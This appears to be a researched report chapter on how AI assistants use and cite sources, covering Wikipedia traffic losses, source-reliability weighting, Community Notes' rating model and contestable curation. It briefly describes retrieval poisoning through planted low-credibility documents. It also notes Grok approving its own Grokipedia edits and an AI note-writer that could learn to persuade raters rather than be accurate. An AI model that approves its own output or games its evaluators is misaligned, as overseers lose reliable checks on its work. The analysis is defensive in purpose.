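In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who looked at a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as answers with no citation. A citation therefore did not raise ratings when people saw that it was irrelevant. But their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall. More generally, people gave lower ratings to answers they checked, but this does not show that checking reduces trust, because people may check the answers they already doubt.

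Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an AI answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. One reason may be that a quick look at a source is not enough to catch errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models and found that, for 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked. The linked pages were usually relevant too, but the share of cited claims that passed a fact check against the page ranged from 24% for the worst model to 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. A reader who checks only that a link leads to a real article on the right subject would miss most of these errors.

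Even a user who carefully compares an answer with its source can learn only whether the two match. If an answer repeated a false claim from Croatian Wikipedia's old article on Jasenovac, a user who opened the article would have found the same claim there.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

When people read an answer without opening its source, the source loses a visitor. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia were 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation blamed search engines that answer questions directly, chatbots trained on Wikipedia's articles, and the move to social media.

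Although the 8% was measured, the explanation for it is an interpretation, because comparing two years cannot separate these causes. The count also depends on distinguishing human readers from bots. The Foundation found that a surge in apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 came from bots. The Pew Research Center reports that bots and other automated visitors viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

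Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan isolated the effect of AI Overviews by comparing languages. Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. The researchers therefore compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. Between the five months before May 2024 and the eight months from May onwards, average monthly visits fell by 15.7% in English and 10.8% in German. The relative change is

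(1 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.108) = 0.945

so English articles received about 5.5% fewer visits than they would have if they had followed the German trend. A comparison with French gave 4.8%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The method assumes that without Overviews, visits in the two languages would have changed by the same proportion. Data from earlier months broadly support this, and the result holds under moderate departures from the assumption but not large ones. The estimate probably understates the effect on searches where an Overview appeared, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many American searches produced no Overview. It also covers only 2024, when fewer people used chatbots and AI search than do now.

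### Do fewer readers mean slower corrections?

In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation warned that a drop in visits could leave Wikipedia with fewer volunteers to improve its articles and fewer donors. This is plausible because volunteers are readers before they become editors, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute.

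There is little evidence that this has already happened. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing, but they cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues that did. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the popular, recently created Wikipedia articles most similar to its output lost more readers than the others. The evidence that they also lost edits was weaker.

Evidence from other websites is mixed. Participation on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. On Reddit, the numbers of comments and commenters rose after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the Overviews link to Reddit so often. But Wikipedia's search traffic fell, even though it also appears often in AI answers.

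None of these studies measured how quickly Wikipedia's editors correct mistakes. Researchers could measure this by repeating the earlier study of how soon editors added drug safety warnings. Corrections may fall by less than the 5% drop in search visits, because experienced editors who watch an article for changes don't need a search engine to find it. The loss may matter more for obscure articles that nobody watches, where a passing reader is most likely to notice an error.

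### A few readers checking for everyone

The low click rates are less worrying if the few people who check can protect everyone else. Suppose that n people read the same false claim, that each opens the cited source with probability c, and that a share r of those who open it notice the error and report it. The chance that at least one person reports it is

P = 1 − (1 − c · r)ⁿ

If c is 1%, as in the Pew data, and r is 10%, this chance is about 10% for a claim with 100 readers, 63% for one with 1,000 and more than 99% for one with 5,000. Rare checking may therefore be enough to catch errors in popular claims, but it leaves most errors on obscure subjects undetected. Without a citation, readers would have to work out where a claim came from before checking it.

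Readers who report errors protect other readers only if their reports lead to corrections that others see. Someone who finds an error in a Wikipedia article can usually fix it for everybody, but when a chatbot misquotes the article, the error is in a private answer that the system may word differently for the next person. Reporting that error helps others only if the developer acts on the report. Grokipedia's readers kept submitting corrections for five months while nobody reviewed them.

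Researchers and journalists also check answers on users' behalf, and citations let them examine thousands of answers at once. Ahrefs, for example, counted how often AI answers cited Grokipedia.

The design of an answer can also affect how many people check. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the exact passage behind each claim so they could compare the two without opening another page.

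## Can an AI system use vetted sources without depending on one of them?

Few users open the sources that an AI assistant cites, so most of the checking has to happen before they see an answer. Developers can do some of it by comparing sources, and curators can guard against a different failure by making their own mistakes easier to find and fix.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
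|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sources by estimated reliability | A source that is often wrong | Errors that most sources share, and lies confined to one subject | Extra model calls |
| Count copies once | Repetition that looks like confirmation | Separate reporters misled by the same official | Tracing where each claim began |
| Show disagreement or decline to answer | False confidence when sources conflict | An error that no document contradicts | Fewer direct answers |
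| Require agreement across opposed groups | Control by one side | Mistakes that both sides share | Many volunteer ratings, and delay |
| Govern the source | Hidden changes and ignored corrections | Abuse that outsiders can see but not stop | Staff and public records |

### Weighting sources by their track record

A system that treats all documents alike is easy to mislead. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tested three small models on multi-step questions and found that, on one set, adding a single low-credibility document per question cut their scores from 36–50 out of 100 to 18–20. Asking the model to spot the bad document is unreliable. In *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), most models struggled to judge the credibility of sources, and some, including GPT-4o, got the judgment completely right as little as 10% of the time.

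Developers can instead work out each source's reliability beforehand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assumed their weights, but Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate them by checking the sources against one another, so nobody has to mark answers by hand. Their method, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. Give each of the N sources the same weight.
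2. For each question in a test set, retrieve documents from every source separately, and have a language model answer from that source alone. If the documents don't support the answer, replace it with "I don't know".
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, add up the weights behind each group, and treat the heaviest group as correct for now.
4. Estimate each source's reliability w as the share of its answers that match, leaving out "I don't know".
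5. Give each source the new weight v = N·w − 1, and repeat from step 3 until the weights settle.

These weights are similar to the log-odds weights but simpler. In one example, the question was when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three had no answer. A simple majority gives the wrong year. But the method had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 26% and 32%, and the third's at 89%. Their weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so 2017 has the higher total weight, 4.34 to 1.48.

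Consulting every source is expensive, so RA-RAG checks sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, until it finds four with relevant documents. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and 1,000 artificial sources, this gave 76.8% accuracy for about $0.0008 per question. Using all 1,000 sources gave 78.0% and cost more than 100 times as much. Using the four most reliable sources without checking whether they covered the subject gave 68.9%.

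Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimation step on real claims by two politicians, using PolitiFact's verdicts as ground truth. From Google News results, they estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims and 53.9% of the other's were true, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% according to PolitiFact. The estimates are close, but the news results may have included fact-checks of the same claims. The researchers acknowledge that the method suits news, where fact-checks are plentiful, better than specialised topics with few references to compare.

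Estimated weights also go out of date. Someone who hacked a reliable account could spread many falsehoods before the next update. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that reduces this delay. After every question, the system updates the scores of the sources it used. Faster updates still don't expose a captured source that publishes falsehoods only about its owner's business. Separate weights for each subject would help, but the developer would need enough test questions on each subject.

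### Counting copies once

A method that estimates sources' reliability from how often they agree will overrate sources that copy the same original. Suppose five news sites always reprint the same agency, which is right on 80% of yes/no questions, and a sixth source works independently and is right on 90%. The five outvote the sixth every time they disagree. RA-RAG would therefore estimate the copies' reliability at 100% and the independent source's at 74%, which is how often it agrees with the agency. To avoid this, the system has to find the copies before it estimates reliability.

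A more recent method from Google goes part of the way. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score each web page only on claims drawn from the other pages, so its author can't choose the test. A model records whether each page supports or contradicts each claim. The score for a pair of pages is then

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

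A page that supports everything agrees with its neighbours as often on mismatched claims as on matched ones, so it scores about zero. The final summary omits pages that score too low. In the researchers' tests, this method made summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate than majority-style methods did. However, their proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that the pages' errors are independent once the truth is known. Two pages that reprint the same press release would agree on every claim it covers, raising each other's scores.

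To see what grouping changes, suppose a user asks whether a factory's emissions are now below the legal limit. Five local news sites report that they are, all relying on the company's press release. The regulator's independent monitoring record shows that they are still above it. Assume that both answers are equally likely before the system checks any source, that each news site is right 80% of the time, and that the record is right 90% of the time.

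| How the system treats the five articles | Chance that emissions are below the limit |
|---|---|
| As five independent sources | 99% |
| As one source, right 80% of the time | 31% |
| As one source, right 60% of the time | 14% |
| As one source plus one article with its own measurements | 64% |

Counting the articles separately gives odds of 4⁵ to 9 in the company's favour. Counting them once gives odds of 4 to 9, so the system should believe the regulator. In the third row, the press release's reliability drops to 60% because the company has an interest in the answer. The last row shows why the system shouldn't merge articles just because they agree. If one reporter had arranged independent measurements, that article would count separately and change the answer back to yes.

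Software can use several kinds of evidence to find the copies: shared passages, links, an agency's name in the byline and publication dates. Repeated mistakes are especially strong evidence, like the grammatical error that Grokipedia took over from Wikipedia. Checking every pair among 20 retrieved documents takes only 190 comparisons, which requires little computation. Interpreting the similarities is harder, because a language model can reword a press release until little of the original text remains, while two independent reports of one event may share many words.

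Even if the system grouped articles perfectly by their text, it would miss a common source of error, such as a spokesperson who separately misled all five reporters. It would need to group the articles by who supplied the information, which an article may not disclose.

### Reporting a conflict or declining to answer

In the factory example, the best estimate still has a 31% chance of being wrong. An assistant could explain that the regulator's record contradicts a company statement, which the five news articles rely on. This gives the user more information than a bare "no" or a remark that sources disagree.

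*EvidentialRAG* (2026) builds a system that treats each passage as evidence with an origin, a degree of support and a degree of uncertainty, and records which passages conflict. The paper argues that a system that can explain why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than one that always gives a single fluent reply.

An assistant can also decline to answer. Whether it should depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, then answering is better only when the chance p of being right satisfies

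p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With c = 19, which might suit a question about a drug dose, it should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. In the factory example, it is 69% sure of the regulator's figure, so it should answer only if a mistake would do less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct answer would do good.

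Models are better at noticing that documents are irrelevant than that they are false. Most models in *RAGCap-Bench* acknowledged that they couldn't answer when the documents were irrelevant to the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models a harder test by replacing the correct name in a fluent passage with a wrong name of the same kind. Instructing the models to abstain did not solve the problem, because the altered passage appears to answer the question and so gives the model no cue to abstain. The paper also cites 2025 research in which strong models often made up an answer when their documents did not contain enough information.

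A model told to decline whenever its documents are insufficient to answer a question would withhold facts it had learned in training. *DeclineCraft* (2026) is a benchmark that accounts for both what the documents contain and what the model learned in training. If an assistant declines too readily, anyone who can plant one contradictory document can also stop it from answering.

A system that shows disagreement between its sources risks false balance. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, compares an ordinary request for a report with a "balanced" version. The balanced prompt tells the model to "hedge accordingly" and consider all perspectives, but it doesn't ask the model to assess how strong the evidence for each one is. An assistant that followed such a prompt could give equal space to historians and to people who deny the Jasenovac killings, as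 Croatian Wikipedia did.

The title of *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) suggests a better principle, that knowledge conflicts "Need a Prior, Not a Rule". A prior is an estimate of how likely a claim is before the system reads the conflicting documents. If decades of independent research support one side, a single new web page should barely change the estimate or the answer. If the question is evenly contested, the system should present both sides. In either case, it can report only the conflicts it finds, so it will miss an error that appears in every retrieved document.

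### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Weighting and grouping still leave someone in charge of the system's judgments. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is meant to replace that person's judgment with agreement among people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

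Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, described the model behind this decision. It predicts the rating that person u gives note n, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this person is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the person and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings rather than from anyone's stated politics. Their product is high when the person and the note lean the same way. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness beyond what viewpoint explains. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main version of the model now requires i_n to be at least 0.40 and f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

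Suppose two equal camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and normally give an average rating of 0.5. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the model can fit these ratings with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0, so X doesn't show the note. If both camps rate it 1, viewpoint can't account for the ratings, so i_n rises towards 0.5.

It reaches that level only slowly, because the model penalises high values of i_n to avoid trusting a handful of ratings. Laprevotte calculates that a note with k ratings gets

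i_n = m · k / (k + 8.97)

where m is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the model expects from the raters' habits and viewpoints. In the example, m is 0.5, so even a note that everyone likes needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

### What Community Notes gets right and what it misses

Published notes are mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the feature for its owner, cites a study in *JAMA* in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, then at Twitter, people who saw a selected note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

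Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Beyond the Crowd* and got less favourable results. AI models judged whether each health note was helpful, cited relevant evidence and represented that evidence correctly. Of the notes that volunteers had rated helpful, 73% passed all three checks. The researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This doesn't contradict the vaccine study, because a note can fail on relevance or helpfulness without being false.

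Coverage is a much bigger weakness. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, publishes 6%. Late notes do less good. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a note attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, and one attached after 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

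*Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok to check. About 7% of the posts that Grok judged false had a visible Community Note, compared with about 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok makes mistakes too, but notes seem usually to flag the right posts while missing most false ones. NewsGuard, which sells its own ratings, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93% of the false claims it tracked about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A missing note, like a missing fact-checker's verdict, is therefore no sign that a post is true.

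Many notes fail for lack of ratings rather than lack of support. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that missed only the 0.40 threshold and found that a third would pass if they received enough additional ratings like the ones they already had. He proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on every measure, as that of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have published about 36,000 more notes, which a sample of raters judged to be as good as those that only X's rule published.

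Community Notes also depends partly on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that at least 5% of English notes on misleading posts linked to fact-checkers. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. The researchers call this heavy reliance, which seems too strong for 7%, although their count leaves out notes that cite a news article based on a fact-check. When several notes and a fact-checker agree, an assistant should check whether the notes cite the fact-checker before counting them as separate sources.

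### Pressure on the raters

Agreement between opposed groups is harder to fake than a majority, but organised users can still prevent it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note gained helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost that status. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another.

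The rules can also discourage honest dissent. Since September 2022, volunteers have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after this change. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between a shared viewpoint and a helpful rating dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

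The researchers take this drop in correlation as evidence that minority raters began to vote with the expected majority. It could also mean that people had started judging notes more on their merits, which is what X wanted. The programme opened to the wider public at about the same time, which makes the cause harder to isolate. If the researchers are right, some of the agreement between camps is no longer independent evidence. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent, even when those raters disagree with the majority.

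The method also needs two opposing camps. On Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators had driven out their opponents, so a system that looked for agreement would have found plenty of agreement among the remaining editors. When both camps believe the same falsehood, they will reject the note that corrects it.

### When AI writes the notes

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. Human raters still decide which ones to show. By June 2026, a single system that X's owner runs, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, according to Miller and colleagues. AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown per day by 86%. To protect the raters' time, X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on

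hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / all rated notes

where the total includes notes still waiting for a verdict, apart from those with very few ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

This arrangement separates writing from approval, unlike Grokipedia, where Grok approved its own edits. An AI assistant could also work this way, drafting entries for a shared reference collection and leaving approval to people with opposing views.

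But it brings back dependence on one source at an earlier stage, when notes are written. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, and among posts with a helpful note, 42% have only AI-written notes. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. If Grok doesn't recognise a certain kind of falsehood, many posts may get no note for raters to approve. One of the two versions also learned from what people had previously found helpful. If raters confuse fluency with accuracy, as Wu and colleagues found, this training could teach the model to persuade them rather than to be accurate.

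### Making the source itself contestable

A developer may still want to rely heavily on one good encyclopedia or clinical reference. The safest choice is one with strong contestability, meaning outsiders can see how the curator settled a claim, challenge it and get it changed.

Dated versions are the easiest safeguard to add. Each entry should show when somebody last reviewed it, and an assistant should cite the exact version it used. Users of Evrópuvefur's assistant would then see that an answer came from an article written in 2012. The developer could also find past answers that relied on an entry the curator later withdrew. The review date must change only when somebody reviews the entry. Otherwise, a mass rewrite like Grokipedia's in March 2026 would make every article look freshly checked.

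A public change log shows what the curator altered, but outsiders need to be able to trust it. Wikipedia's edit histories let people document abuse, while Grokipedia's log listed accepted edits as rejected. One remedy is to give each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest code could then detect a change to an older entry. Blockchains work this way, and the decentralised RAG system uses one to protect its reliability scores. These codes reveal later tampering, but they don't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

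An appeals process gives people a way to get errors corrected. It needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision, a deadline and published reasons. If xAI had published the number of suggestions waiting for review and the age of the oldest, outsiders could have spotted Grokipedia's halt within days instead of months. Appeals take staff time, and organised groups can flood the process, so a small curator may have to review potentially harmful errors first.

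The right to copy a source and leave protects its contributors and users when appeals fail. Wikipedia's licence let xAI adapt its articles, and it would have let the editors expelled by Croatian Wikipedia's administrators start a rival edition from the existing text. But a copy starts with few readers and editors, and it inherits every error in the original. AI developers can make leaving more practical by building assistants that can switch to another collection without a redesign. Otherwise, the curator won't take a threat to leave seriously.

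Outside audits can find problems that neither readers nor curators have reported. X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and its data "so anyone can audit" them. Alimohammadi and colleagues used them to rerun the code on past ratings, and Laprevotte used them to test another rule on more than 850,000 notes. X can ignore what they found. A developer who licenses a source has more leverage and can make regular audits a condition of the contract.

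An audit should concentrate on subjects where the curator has something to gain. A random sample would miss the problem in the earlier example of a captured site, but an auditor who checked ten of the 60 answers about the owner's business would find about eight errors. To know which answers to check, the auditor needs the curator to disclose who owns it and who pays it.
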